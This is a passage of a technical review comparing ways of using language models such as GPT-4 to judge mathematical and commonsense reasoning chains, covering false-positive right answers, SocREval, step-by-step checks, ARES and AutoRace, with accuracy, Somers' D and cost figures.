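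Two of their systems had nearly the same rate of wrong answers but different rates of flawed reasoning. One was trained on solutions written by people. It got 22.3% of the answers wrong, and 11.4% of its right answers contained a major mistake. The other was trained on those of its own solutions that reached the right answer. It got 23.5% wrong, and 19.8% of its right answers contained a major mistake. Checking only the final answers would barely distinguish the two systems. The difference in reasoning is uncertain, though, because the raters often disagreed. For the second system, the rate of flawed reasoning is 7.9% if both raters had to find a mistake and 31.7% if one was enough.

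Right answers tend to come with faulty reasoning more often on harder problems. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) reports a hand check of Minerva, a Google model for mathematics, on competition problems from the MATH dataset. About 8% of its right answers had incorrect or incomplete reasoning, rising to 30% at the hardest of the five levels. The average is low partly because Minerva got more of the easy problems right, so they make up a larger share of the right answers.

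Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when they checked solutions to three sets of competition problems by hand. Qwen2.5-Math 72B's false-positive rate rose with the difficulty of the set. General-purpose Llama models had higher rates than Qwen models trained for mathematics, and even the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model had a lower rate than Llama 3.1 70B on the AIME, a difficult American school competition. The annotators were allowed to ignore small errors that did not affect the answer, so stricter checking would have given higher rates.

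Generating more solutions did not eliminate false positives. Wang and colleagues had each model write up to 256 solutions per problem and used a separate scoring model to choose one. The share of right answers and the share that passed the human check both generally increased with the number of attempts, but a gap remained between them. The false-positive rate was much higher when they counted a problem as solved if any attempt had the right answer, since each extra attempt is another chance to reach it by luck.

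Newer models with similar final-answer accuracy can still differ widely in how often their proofs are valid. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) recruited 13 graders who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad or reached the final stage of selection for it. On a set of problems with short answers, such as numbers, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 had similar accuracy. When a solution also had to contain a valid proof, Gemini's accuracy fell by 8% and o3's by almost 30%. Part of o3's drop may come from gaps in its explanations rather than false steps, because a proof also has to justify everything it relies on.

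Mang and colleagues chose 32 problems on which their small Qwen model had found the right answer only through flawed reasoning, and gave them to stronger models. GPT-5 reached the right answer on 29, with flawed reasoning on 4 of those. o4-mini reached it on 25, with flawed reasoning on 12. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use because the problems were selected for being easy to get right through flawed reasoning. The physics solutions that Yeadon and colleagues collected are a fairer sample of recent models' work. About 16% of the solutions with right answers contained a false step, close to the 14% that Uesato and colleagues reported for PaLM on grade-school problems, although the physics questions were far harder and the readers stricter.

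## Asking GPT-4 for one verdict on the whole chain

The simplest way to check the reasoning as well as the final answer is to show GPT-4 the whole chain and ask whether anything in it is wrong. Tyen and colleagues' plain whole-chain prompt gives three worked examples, then the question and the chain to be judged. GPT-4 accepts the chain by replying "No" (no mistake) and rejects it by giving a step number.

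Hao and colleagues report that these replies average one token, about a word or part of one, so GPT-4 cannot write out any checks before giving its verdict. For a StrategyQA chain, the input is about 500 tokens and the verdict costs half a cent.

The table covers the three tasks whose scores are comparable with those of other judges. It omits arithmetic, logical deduction and word sorting, where the prompt's much lower scores seem to be exact-location scores. The last column gives the accuracy of a grader that rejects every chain.

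| Task | Accuracy | Recall on correct chains | Recall on incorrect chains | Balanced accuracy | Rejecting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| StrategyQA | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Cosmos QA | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.83 |

The results on GSM8K and StrategyQA are good for such a simple method, and the errors are split about equally between correct and incorrect chains. On Cosmos QA, GPT-4 is less accurate than a grader that rejects every chain, though its balanced accuracy is still above chance.

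### A score from one to five

For their method SocREval, He and colleagues asked GPT-4 for more than a single token. The name comes from the Socratic method of teaching by questions. SocREval was meant to replace the automatic metrics ROSCOE and the later ReCEval, which use small language models to measure properties such as consistency between steps and need training on human-written chains. Even with the best reference-free ROSCOE metric chosen for each dataset, the correlation with human scores averaged only 0.26. The best ReCEval metric reached 0.36 on GSM8K, the only one of these datasets with a ReCEval result.

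The basic version of their prompt puts to GPT-4 the same question that the ROSCOE annotators answered, on the same scale from 1 to 5. It includes one worked example with a score. He and colleagues then tried three additional instructions:

- **Reminder:** take both the explanation and the answer into account.
- **Analysis:** write an assessment of the chain before scoring it.
- **Own solution:** answer the question yourself before scoring the chain.

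SocREval combines all three. GPT-4 first writes its own solution, then uses it to analyse the chain, and finally gives a score. Because GPT-4 generates each word based on the text before it, putting the score last means it can draw on both the solution and the analysis.

### Somers' D

He and colleagues compared the judge's scores with the human ones by Somers' D. The measure looks at chains two at a time, as the University of Virginia Library's *Understanding Somers' D* explains. Take every pair of chains to which humans gave different scores. A pair is concordant if the judge gave the higher score to the chain that humans also preferred, and discordant if it gave the higher score to the other one. Pairs that the judge scored equally count as neither. Then

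Somers' D = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / (all pairs with different human scores).

Here is a small example with invented scores:

| Chain | Human score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1 | 2 |
| C | 5 | 2 |
| D | 5 | 4 |

Humans scored the chains differently in four pairs: A and C, A and D, B and C, and B and D. The judge scored D above A and B, as humans did, but gave C the same score as A and B. That makes two concordant pairs and no discordant ones, so Somers' D is (2 − 0) / 4 = 0.5.

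Somers' D depends only on the order of the scores, so the judge's 4 for chain D, where humans gave a 5, did not lower it. But if a researcher accepted only chains that scored 5, this judge would reject all four chains. A high Somers' D therefore doesn't guarantee good yes/no verdicts, which also depend on the cut-off.

If the judge and the humans both give yes/no verdicts, Somers' D has a simple relation to the two recalls. Pair each chain that humans call correct with each one that they call incorrect. With recalls r₁ and r₂, the share of concordant pairs is r₁ × r₂ and the share of discordant pairs is (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂), so

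Somers' D = r₁ + r₂ − 1,

which is twice the balanced accuracy minus one. He and colleagues ran such a test, counting only a 5 as positive. Somers' D averaged 0.37 for the basic prompt and 0.51 for SocREval, which corresponds to balanced accuracies of about 0.69 and 0.76.

### Which instruction helped where

On the full five-point scale, SocREval raised the mean from 0.40 to 0.58. The four datasets include DROP and e-SNLI, where a model explains whether one sentence supports another. The SocREval paper tested each instruction alone and also removed each in turn from the full prompt.

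| Prompt | GSM8K | e-SNLI | DROP | Cosmos QA | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 0.57 | 0.24 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Basic + reminder | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Basic + analysis | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Basic + own solution | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| All three (SocREval) | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| All but the reminder | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
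| All but the analysis | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| All but the own solution | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.51 |

On GSM8K, most of the gain comes from having GPT-4 solve the problem first. One problem asks how many times Peter can go to the movies with $42 if he spends $7 on a ticket and $7 on popcorn each time. The chain subtracts $14 from $42 once and divides the remaining $28 by 7, which gives 4. Humans scored the chain 2, but GPT-4 with the basic prompt scored it 5. When GPT-4 had to write its own solution first, it divided 42 by 14, got 3, and scored the chain 2.

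With the basic prompt, GPT-4 scored GSM8K chains with right answers about as humans did, but often scored chains with wrong answers too high. Writing its own solution gave it an answer to compare with the chain's. ROSCOE's best metric reached 0.81 on GSM8K when it compared chains with human-written solutions, so GPT-4's solutions seem to have worked about as well as human ones. These are grade-school problems, though, and GPT-4 may have seen some of them in training.

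The analysis mattered most on e-SNLI. In one example, the question is whether a scene of two women embracing "while holding to go packages" supports the claim that two women are holding packages. The model writes that the women are probably embracing because they are friends or family, and answers yes. The answer is right, but the explanation is mostly irrelevant. A judge that answers the question itself will also answer yes, so comparing the two answers doesn't test the explanation.

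The correlations with individual faults fit this account. On e-SNLI, the basic prompt's scores barely correlated with whether annotators had marked a missing step (−0.04), and the own-solution instruction did not change that. With the analysis, the correlation rose to 0.45.

The reminder had the smallest effect, although it helped in individual cases. One chain about 27 unicorns correctly calculates that a third of them, 9, are in the Scottish Highlands. It then doubles the 9 to find how many of those are female, when it should have taken two thirds. GPT-4 scored this chain 4 with the basic prompt and 2 with the reminder, which matched the human score.

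Nothing helped much on Cosmos QA. SocREval raised Somers' D from 0.39 to 0.42, but He and colleagues found that rewording the full prompt shifted the result by about 0.03 (one standard deviation). Leaving out the judge's own solution gave the best result, 0.45, but that difference is just as small. Unlike an arithmetic problem, which has one answer to check against, an everyday story allows many reasonable explanations, and GPT-4's is only one of them. The labels may also limit the result, since the human scores on this task barely reflect contradictions of the story or faulty logic.

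SocREval costs about twice as much as the basic prompt. That seems well worth it for reproducing human scores on GSM8K chains. The benefit is less clear for a yes/no verdict, because in Hao and colleagues' test on GSM8K, the plain one-token prompt had an accuracy of 0.90 and SocREval had 0.89.

### When the judge's own solution is wrong

If a judge solves the problem first and gets it wrong, a sound chain will look mistaken because it differs from the judge's solution. A chain with the same error will match that solution and pass.

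A problem about a running contest on a 100-yard football field illustrates both dangers. Blake runs back and forth 15 times. Kelly runs back and forth once, then runs to the 40-yard line and back 34 times. The task is to find how much farther the winner runs. Blake covers 15 × 200 = 3,000 yards and Kelly covers 200 + 34 × 80 = 2,920, so the answer is 80. The chain, which humans scored 2, counts every run one way only, leaves out Kelly's first lap, and gets 1,500 − 1,360 = 140.

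With only the own-solution instruction, GPT-4 also arrived at 1,500, 1,360 and 140, and scored the chain 4. With the full SocREval prompt, it got 3,000 for Blake and 2,720 for Kelly, again leaving out Kelly's first lap, so it answered 280 and scored the chain 2. He and colleagues present this as a success because the score matches the human one, but GPT-4's own answer is wrong. A sound chain ending in the correct answer, 80, would also have disagreed with it and might well have received the same low score.

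Hao and colleagues found a case in their arithmetic set where GPT-4, following the SocREval prompt, made the same mistake in its own solution as the chain it was judging, and accepted the chain. AutoRace, which gives GPT-4 a list of criteria and does not ask it to solve the problem, caught the mistake.

To see what the comparison can and cannot do, suppose that a judge accepts a chain exactly when the two final answers agree, and that it solves a share a of the problems correctly. It then accepts

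- a share a of the sound chains with a right answer;
- a share a of the false-positive chains;
- chains with a wrong answer only when it makes an error that leads to the same answer.

If this judge gets better at solving the problems, it will reject fewer sound chains but accept more false-positive ones. A perfect solver would get 25 miles for Henry's bike trip and accept the chain for that problem, because it would only be checking the chain's final answer against its own.

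Newer models show this tendency, though no real judge is quite so simple. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, a paper from June 2026, tests how well reasoning models judge mathematics solutions that have a valid answer but a trivial flaw in the reasoning. Frontier models solved the problems almost perfectly, yet some scored as low as 48% at judging the solutions. People were only 6% worse at grading than at solving. The models' written reasoning suggests that they often worked out the answer first and then looked for it in the solution.

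Some of GPT-4's judging errors don't come from solving the problem wrongly. In one problem, Mike scores 4 points in the first half of a ping-pong session and 25% more in the second, and the chain correctly gives 4 + 5 = 9. Humans rated the chain 5. GPT-4 wrote a solution that also came to 9, but rated the chain 1. When asked for an analysis instead of a solution, it rated the chain 2, objecting that the second half should be 5 points, which is what the chain says.

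### The sound chains that SocREval rejects

Hao and colleagues ran SocREval on their six tasks. On GSM8K it was equally good at accepting sound chains and rejecting flawed ones, but on three other tasks it rejected far too many sound chains.

| Task | Accuracy | Recall on correct chains | Recall on incorrect chains | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
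| StrategyQA | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Cosmos QA | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

On StrategyQA, SocREval accepted about 17 of the 71 sound chains, while the plain prompt accepted 59. On Cosmos QA, SocREval had lower balanced accuracy than the plain prompt (0.60 against 0.66). Its accuracy was higher (0.80 against 0.72) only because it rejects nearly every chain and most of the chains in that dataset are flawed.

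Hao and colleagues write in their appendix that SocREval's performance drops on chains that humans labelled incorrect, but their tables show the drop on correct chains. The tables must be right, because recalls of 0.24 on the 71 correct chains and 0.96 on the 129 incorrect ones give an overall accuracy of about 0.71, which matches the published figure. Swapping the recalls would give 0.50.

Hao and colleagues attribute the judge's errors to GPT-4 failing to solve the problem itself and then comparing the chain with a wrong reference. That is plausible for arithmetic, but it cannot be the main reason on StrategyQA, where every question has a yes/no answer and half of the 200 chains end in the right one. A judge that only compared answers would accept the right-answer chains when its own answer was right and the wrong-answer chains when its own answer was wrong. If it were equally accurate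 on both sets of questions, it would accept about 100 chains in total, whatever its accuracy. SocREval accepted about 22, so it must have rejected many chains whose answers matched its own.

A more likely explanation is the cut-off. SocREval returns a score from 1 to 5, and Hao and colleagues do not say how they turned it into a verdict of correct or incorrect. If they accepted only a 5, as He and colleagues did in their own two-class test, they would have rejected a chain that scored 4 because its reasoning was good but brief. The judge could then have ranked the chains well and still had a recall of 0.24. Without the raw scores, we cannot tell whether a cut-off of 4 would have given a much better result or let in too many flawed chains.

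The prompt may also be poorly suited to StrategyQA. He and colleagues chose their instructions for datasets where the question contains all the necessary information. They left out another Socratic strategy, in which the judge looks for outside evidence, but noted that it could matter for StrategyQA, where the model has to supply the facts itself. SocREval also needs a worked example for each task. When Hao and colleagues used the GSM8K prompt for every task, accuracy on StrategyQA fell from 0.71 to 0.63, slightly below what rejecting every chain would achieve, while accuracy on word sorting rose from 0.77 to 0.81.

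The two groups probably also used different versions of GPT-4. He and colleagues used the June 2023 version, at $0.03 per thousand input tokens. The costs Hao and colleagues report work out to $0.01, the price of the later GPT-4 Turbo. The newer model may give fewer 5s, which could explain some of the severity.

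## Checking the chain one step at a time

A judge that gives one verdict on a complete chain can overlook a faulty step in the middle. Tyen and colleagues wrote two prompts that instead ask whether each step is correct, one at a time. With the first, GPT-4 sees the chain so far and answers only "yes" or "no". With the second, it reasons about the step for several sentences before answering. In both cases, the first "no" marks the error and later answers are ignored. If every answer is "yes", the chain passes.

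The word-sorting chain that drops "hypochlorite" shows how this works. The words to sort are "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity", and the model's steps are, in short:

1. The first letters are h (8th in the alphabet), p (16th), p (16th) and c (3rd).
2. So "credulity" comes first and "hypochlorite" second, with "ponderosa" and "phone" still to be ordered.
3. The second letters of those two are o (15th) and h (8th).
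4. So "phone" comes before "ponderosa", and the order is "credulity", "phone", "ponderosa".
5. The answer is "credulity", "hypochlorite", "phone", "ponderosa".

A good step-level judge answers yes for steps 1 to 3 and no for step 4. Its answer for step 5 has no effect. A good whole-chain judge replies "4". The three words in step 4 are in the right order, so the judge has to check them against step 2 to find that a word is missing.

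### How often GPT-4 finds the first mistake

The table gives GPT-4's exact-location scores, in percent, on all five tasks in BIG-Bench Mistake. The last two tasks are not in the AutoRace comparison. One is to track who holds which object after a series of swaps, and the other is to find the brackets that would close a sequence.

| Task | Average steps | One verdict | Bare step checks | Written step checks |
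|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 11.7 | 35.0 | 44.3 | 34.0 |
| Logical deduction | 8.3 | 40.7 | 67.7 | 10.3 |
| Multistep arithmetic | 5.0 | 44.0 | 42.7 | 41.0 |
| Tracking objects | 5.4 | 62.3 | 65.3 | 90.7 |
| Closing brackets | 24.5 | 17.1 | 44.3 | 41.0 |
| Mean | | 39.8 | 52.9 | 43.4 |

GPT-4's best mean accuracy, 52.9%, came from judging each step without writing out its reasoning. That is poor, given that people without special training agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were. Writing out the reasoning lowered accuracy on every task except tracking objects, where it raised accuracy a lot, probably because GPT-4 has to work out who holds what after each swap.

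GPT-4's score of 10.3 on logical deduction looks like a technical failure. Tyen and colleagues also tested whether finding any mistake in a chain predicts a wrong final answer. With written checks, GPT-4 got a weighted F1 score of 24 on logical deduction. Excessive strictness can't explain this, since a judge that rejected every chain would get 78. GPT-4 also got none of the six error-free chains right, which rules out excessive leniency. Perhaps many of its replies contained no verdict that a program could read.

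### Why step checks reject more sound chains

Most of these chains contain a mistake, so the scores provide little evidence of how the judge treats error-free ones. GPT-4 accepted 88% of the 34 error-free word-sorting chains when it gave one verdict per chain, 82% with bare step checks and 59% with written step checks. Tyen and colleagues hypothesize that if each request has some chance of finding a mistake, the judge is more likely to report at least one when it gets more requests.

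Suppose that the judge wrongly rejects each sound step with probability f, and that its errors on different steps are independent. A sound chain of n steps passes only if all n steps pass, so

share of sound chains accepted = (1 − f)ⁿ.

Word-sorting chains average 11.7 steps. If 59% of sound chains pass, then 1 − f = 0.59^(1/11.7) = 0.956, where f is the share of sound steps the judge wrongly rejects, about 4.4%. So a judge that is right about 96% of sound steps still rejects 41% of sound chains. To match the 88% that GPT-4 accepted when it gave one verdict per chain, the judge would have to be right about 99% of sound steps. At f = 4.4%, it would reject about half of sound 15-step chains and about 90% of sound 50-step chains. These figures are rough because, with only 34 chains, f could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 7%.

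Bare and written checks both give one verdict per step, yet the implied f rises from under 2% for bare checks to over 4% for written ones, so the number of verdicts cannot be the whole explanation. In a written check, GPT-4 writes several sentences and can make a mistake or invent an objection in any of them, so each verdict is more likely to be a false alarm.

The assumption that false alarms are independent is also doubtful. A judge that misreads the notation in one step may well misread it in the next, so false alarms probably cluster in the same chains. More sound chains would then pass than the formula predicts for a given f, and the f that produced the 59% would be higher than 4%.

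False alarms also affect flawed chains, because the judge must pass every correct step before it reaches the first mistake. If that mistake is at step k and the judge recognises it with probability d, the judge names the right step with probability (1 − f)ᵏ⁻¹ × d. With f at 4.4%, a false alarm comes first in a third of chains whose first mistake is at step 10. False alarms also raise the share of flawed chains that the judge rejects. A judge with this f that never recognised a real mistake would still reject about 38% of flawed chains of average length.

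Newer models wrongly reject fewer correct chains when checks are repeated. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, rejected a proof if any of several checks found a flaw. Their most efficient procedure checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, for up to seven checks. On 300 olympiad-level proofs, GPT-5-mini accepted 92% of the correct ones with a single check and 86% with this procedure. Seven independent checks, each as error-prone as the single check, would have accepted only 0.923⁷ = 57%, so either the false alarms cluster on the same proofs or the narrower checks raise fewer of them. The share of flawed proofs rejected rose from about 68% to 84%, which more than made up for the additional correct proofs rejected.

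Some of the apparent false alarms were real errors that the annotators had missed. Huang's team reviewed 20 cases where GPT-5-mini had rejected a proof labelled correct, and found a critical error in 10, a minor one in 6 and a baseless objection in 4. For Qwen3-30B, a smaller model, 18 of 20 objections were baseless. GPT-4's rejections in word sorting are probably mostly mistakes, given how closely the annotators agreed. Arithmetic is less clear, because some chains labelled error-free have a final answer marked wrong.

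### The same prompts with GPT-4 Turbo

Hao and colleagues used the same three prompts in the AutoRace comparison. On word sorting, arithmetic and logical deduction, their scores for a single verdict on the whole chain and for step checks without written reasoning match those Tyen and colleagues report for GPT-4 Turbo almost to the second decimal place. This match, like their costs, suggests that the judge was GPT-4 Turbo. Tyen and colleagues did not run step checks with written reasoning on that model because of cost and usage limits, so those figures come only from Hao and colleagues. The table shows the share of error-free chains that each judge accepted.

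| Task | Error-free chains | Judge | One verdict | Bare step checks | Written step checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 34 | GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.59 |
| Word sorting | 34 | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.14 |
| Arithmetic | 62 | GPT-4 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Arithmetic | 62 | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Logical deduction | 6 | GPT-4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Logical deduction | 6 | GPT-4 Turbo | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

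On word sorting and arithmetic, both judges accept fewer sound chains with each column to the right. The fall is steeper for GPT-4 Turbo, whose written checks imply an f of about 15% on word sorting. On logical deduction, the two judges give opposite results with written checks, which again suggests that a technical problem caused GPT-4's score of zero.

Chain length is not the main reason acceptance rates differ between tasks. Arithmetic chains are less than half as long as word-sorting chains, yet GPT-4 Turbo accepts a smaller share of the sound ones. Its acceptance rate of 0.11 over five steps implies that it wrongly rejects about 36% of sound arithmetic steps.

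On the other three tasks, written checks accepted 0.82 of the sound chains for GSM8K, 0.78 for StrategyQA and 0.13 for Cosmos QA. StrategyQA chains have about four steps, so 0.78 corresponds to a per-step false-alarm rate, f, of about 6%. For a four-step Cosmos QA explanation, 0.13 would require an f of 40%, which is too high to blame on the number of steps checked. More likely, a strict reader can find a gap in almost any explanation of an everyday story.

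### What the location is worth

Step checks raise these false alarms, but they often locate the error better. In chains that contain a mistake, GPT-4 identified the faulty step in 28% of word-sorting chains when it gave one verdict on the whole chain, and in 39% with bare step checks. The share rose from 39% to 67% on logical deduction but stayed at 42% on arithmetic.

Tyen (2024), in *Can large language models identify and correct their mistakes?*, points out that the location of a mistake can be known when the right answer is not. A model can then redo the faulty step and continue from there. Tyen and colleagues tried this with PaLM 2, using human labels to locate the mistake. PaLM 2 wrote up to eight new versions of the faulty step, and the researchers picked one that differed from the original and had the model finish the chain.

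| Task | Wrong answers repaired, true location | Wrong answers repaired, random location | Right answers spoiled, true location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% |
| Multistep arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0% |

Retrying from a random step corrects some wrong answers, but retrying from the actual mistake corrects about twice as many. The method also rewrites false-positive chains, which makes some right answers wrong. Whether it improves accuracy overall therefore depends on the model's initial accuracy. On the object-tracking task, it corrected 43.9% of wrong answers and spoiled 6.7% of right ones. Tyen and colleagues calculate that, at these rates, a model with 50% accuracy would improve to 68.6%, but one with 99% would drop to 92.8%.

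The researchers also simulated less reliable methods of locating mistakes. On most tasks, once the location was right about 60% to 70% of the time, correction fixed a larger share of wrong answers than the share of right answers it spoiled. GPT-4's best mean score, 52.9, is below that range, although it reached the range on logical deduction and tracking objects.

### What the checks cost

Hao and colleagues report the average cost of judging one chain, for long word-sorting chains and short StrategyQA chains.

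| Task | Prompt | Input tokens | Output tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | One verdict | 2,265 | 1 | $0.023 |
| Word sorting | Bare step checks | 17,517 | 12 | $0.176 |
| Word sorting | Written step checks | 26,839 | 5,504 | $0.434 |
| StrategyQA | One verdict | 507 | 1 | $0.005 |
| StrategyQA | Bare step checks | 1,349 | 4 | $0.014 |
| StrategyQA | Written step checks | 2,688 | 575 | $0.044 |

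Written step checks cost about 9 times as much as a single verdict per chain on StrategyQA and about 19 times as much on word sorting, where checking all 300 chains costs about $130 instead of $7. Most of the expense comes from repeating the worked examples, the question and the chain so far in every request. SocREval, which writes one analysis of the complete chain, costs only $0.030 per chain on the same task.

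The bare checks used 12 output tokens, close to the average of 11.7 steps, so Hao and colleagues seem to have asked about every step, even after a "no". Stopping at the first "no" would give the same verdicts for less money.

### Steps that rest on earlier mistakes

A later step can follow correctly from an earlier mistake. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that starts from x/(3x − 7) = 2/5. The model miscopies 2/5 as 3/5, then makes an arithmetic slip and writes 5x = 9x − 20. It correctly solves this equation to get x = 5, but the solution to the original equation is x = 14. The last step could count as correct because its algebra is valid, or as incorrect because its conclusion is false.

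The judge can avoid this question by stopping at the first error, as the annotators did. This is enough to accept or reject a chain, but it leaves the later steps unchecked, and they may contain a second, unrelated mistake.

Another approach is to limit what the judge sees. *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) had models list the premises of each step, then gave the judge only those premises so that irrelevant text would not affect its judgment. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) added a separate label for valid steps that rest on a faulty one. On GSM8K chains with wrong answers, GPT-4o identified 13% of such steps when it saw all the earlier text. It identified 45% when it first picked out each step's premises and a program then traced the faulty ones forward. Its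 accuracy on correct steps fell from 96% to 94%. Smaller models lost more accuracy with this method. On GSM8K chains with right answers, for example, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 92% to 65%. Another model, o1-preview, made most of the reference labels, and the researchers disagreed with 5 of the 71 error labels they checked.

You and colleagues' method, ARES, judges each step only from premises that have already passed. It uses a language model to estimate the probability that a set of premises supports a step, and goes through the chain many times:

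1. Start with the facts given in the question.
2. Estimate the probability that the current premises support the next step.
3. Add that step to the premises with this probability, and otherwise leave it out.
4. Repeat for the following step with whatever premises remain.

A step's score is its average probability over all the runs:

score of step k = sum over premise sets S of P(S) × P(S supports step k).

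Suppose a faulty step has a probability of 0.1, and the next step has a probability of 1 if the faulty step is among the premises and 0 if it isn't. The next step then scores 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. A judge that took every earlier step as given would score it 1.

For a chain of m steps, ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²) runs are enough to estimate every score to within ε with probability at least 1 − δ. With ten steps and both ε and δ at 0.1, that is 265 runs, though many of them repeat an earlier question and need no new request. The guarantee covers only sampling error, so more runs won't correct a score that is wrong because the language model misjudged whether a step follows from its premises.

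You et al. compared ARES with two alternatives, using GPT-4o-mini for all three. One checks each step with all earlier steps as premises, much as Tyen et al. do. The other, which they call an LLM judge, reads the whole chain and rates every step at once. The table gives macro-F1, which averages how well a method identifies sound steps and how well it identifies unsound ones.

| Dataset | ARES | All earlier steps as premises | LLM judge |
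|---|---|---|---|
| PRMBench | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| DeltaBench | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| ClaimTrees | 0.90 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| CaptainCookRecipes | 0.63 | 0.43 | 0.53 |

ARES clearly beats both alternatives only on ClaimTrees and CaptainCookRecipes, which You et al. built so that errors would carry forward. On the more natural chains of PRMBench and DeltaBench, at least one simpler method does about as well. With the small model Qwen3-4B, the LLM judge won on PRMBench, 0.68 to 0.64.

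One ClaimTrees chain uses a rule that does not exist to derive "SG", then correctly applies a real rule to "SG". The LLM judge rejects the first of these steps and accepts the second, while ARES rejects both. This difference does not affect the verdict on the whole chain, because one rejected step is enough to reject it. ARES is more useful when someone needs to know which later conclusions can still be trusted.

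False alarms can also affect later steps, because if ARES drops a sound step, the steps that need it lose their support. In the same chain, two sound steps before the error scored 0.79 and 0.82, while the method that keeps all earlier steps gave them 1.00. Part of this difference is deliberate, since ARES also leaves out each given fact 5% of the time. Whether such steps pass depends on the threshold, which You and colleagues chose using labelled examples.

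Rechecking each objection can remove some false alarms. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite proofs as blocks, each with its own premises and conclusion. When checking a block, the model assumed that the blocks supporting it were correct. In a final pass, it decided which objections counted as errors in the original steps. They ran this procedure eight times with GPT-5.4 mini and kept every error that any run reported. On competition proofs, this flagged 28% fewer sound steps per proof than eight runs of a judge that read the whole proof, and both found about 90% of the faulty steps. The full procedure also worked better than grading the original steps one at a time, with or without the rest of the solution.

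## Judging with a list of criteria drawn from past errors

The judges described so far all depend on instructions and worked examples that people wrote in advance. In AutoRace, built by Hao and colleagues, GPT-4 looks at a few failed attempts at a task, writes a list of criteria for that task, and then judges new reasoning chains against the list. Hao, Gu and colleagues called the method RICE in *LLM Reasoners*, an earlier workshop version of the AutoRace paper.

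### From wrong answers to criteria

AutoRace starts from a set of questions x, each with a reference answer yᵣ and a reference solution zᵣ. It builds the list in four stages:

1. A "student" model answers a question with a chain z and a final answer y.
2. If y differs from yᵣ, the chain joins a set of errors. Sampling stops when the set holds n chains, and Hao and colleagues used n = 4.
3. GPT-4 compares each of these chains with its reference solution and describes the mistake.
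4. GPT-4 condenses the mistakes into criteria that are general enough for other questions.

The paper presents stages 3 and 4 separately, but the GSM8K prompt combines them in one request. The prompt includes the reference solution because GPT-4 may be able to find a mistake in a problem it could not solve.

These are the four errors behind the GSM8K list:

| Problem | Right answer | Student's answer | Mistake |
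|---|---|---|---|
| Ducks lay 16 eggs a day. Their owner uses 7 and sells the rest at $2 each. What does she earn a day? | $18 | $6 | Works out (16 − 7) × 2 as 6 |
| Claire eats a 3-egg omelet every day. How many dozen eggs does she eat in 4 weeks? | 7 | 84 | Gives eggs instead of dozens |
| Two pairs of heels, one at $33 and one at twice that, together cost $5 less than some boots. What do the boots cost? | $104 | $94 | Subtracts the $5 instead of adding it |
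| Mark buys a $400 radiator at 80% off and pays for 3 hours of labour at $50 an hour. What does he pay? | $230 | $470 | Charges him the 80% instead of the remaining 20% |

GPT-4 wrote six criteria from these mistakes: accurate arithmetic, understanding of the problem, correct use of mathematical concepts, correct units, a final answer that addresses the question, and a logical step-by-step explanation. Only the criterion about units clearly comes from a particular mistake, the one about Claire's eggs. The others would apply to almost any mathematics homework. The mistakes about the boots and the radiator were quite specific, but the criteria seem to reflect them only in general advice such as "Comprehend the details and conditions of the question accurately."

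### One reply that covers every step

To judge a new chain, GPT-4 receives the question, the chain and the list, without a reference answer or solution. Its instructions are to go through each criterion, examine each step, and output "INCORRECT" if any step fails. In the chain about Claire's eggs, both multiplications are right (3 × 7 = 21 and 4 × 21 = 84), so a judge that only rechecked the arithmetic would pass it. The criterion about units should lead GPT-4 to compare the 84 with the word "dozens" in the question and reject the chain.

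AutoRace has GPT-4 judge the steps and the whole chain in one request, so GPT-4 itself has to apply the rule that one bad step makes the chain incorrect. It could express doubt about a step and still accept the chain, which cannot happen when each step is judged separately and any "no" rejects the chain.

The single reply also limits how thorough the check can be. On word sorting, AutoRace's replies average 435 tokens for chains of about 12 steps, or 37 tokens per step, while the written step checks use about 470 per step. That is enough for a short remark on each step, but hardly enough to test each one against every criterion. But AutoRace costs less than the step checks, at $0.027 per chain compared with $0.434 on word sorting, and $0.014 compared with $0.044 on StrategyQA.

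Checking each criterion in a separate request might improve accuracy. *RubricEval* (2026), which tests how well judges decide whether a response follows its instructions, reports that judges were more reliable when they checked one criterion per request, and also when they reasoned before deciding. AutoRace has GPT-4 reason but puts all the criteria into one request. Separating six criteria would take six times as many requests.

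### Agreement with the human labels

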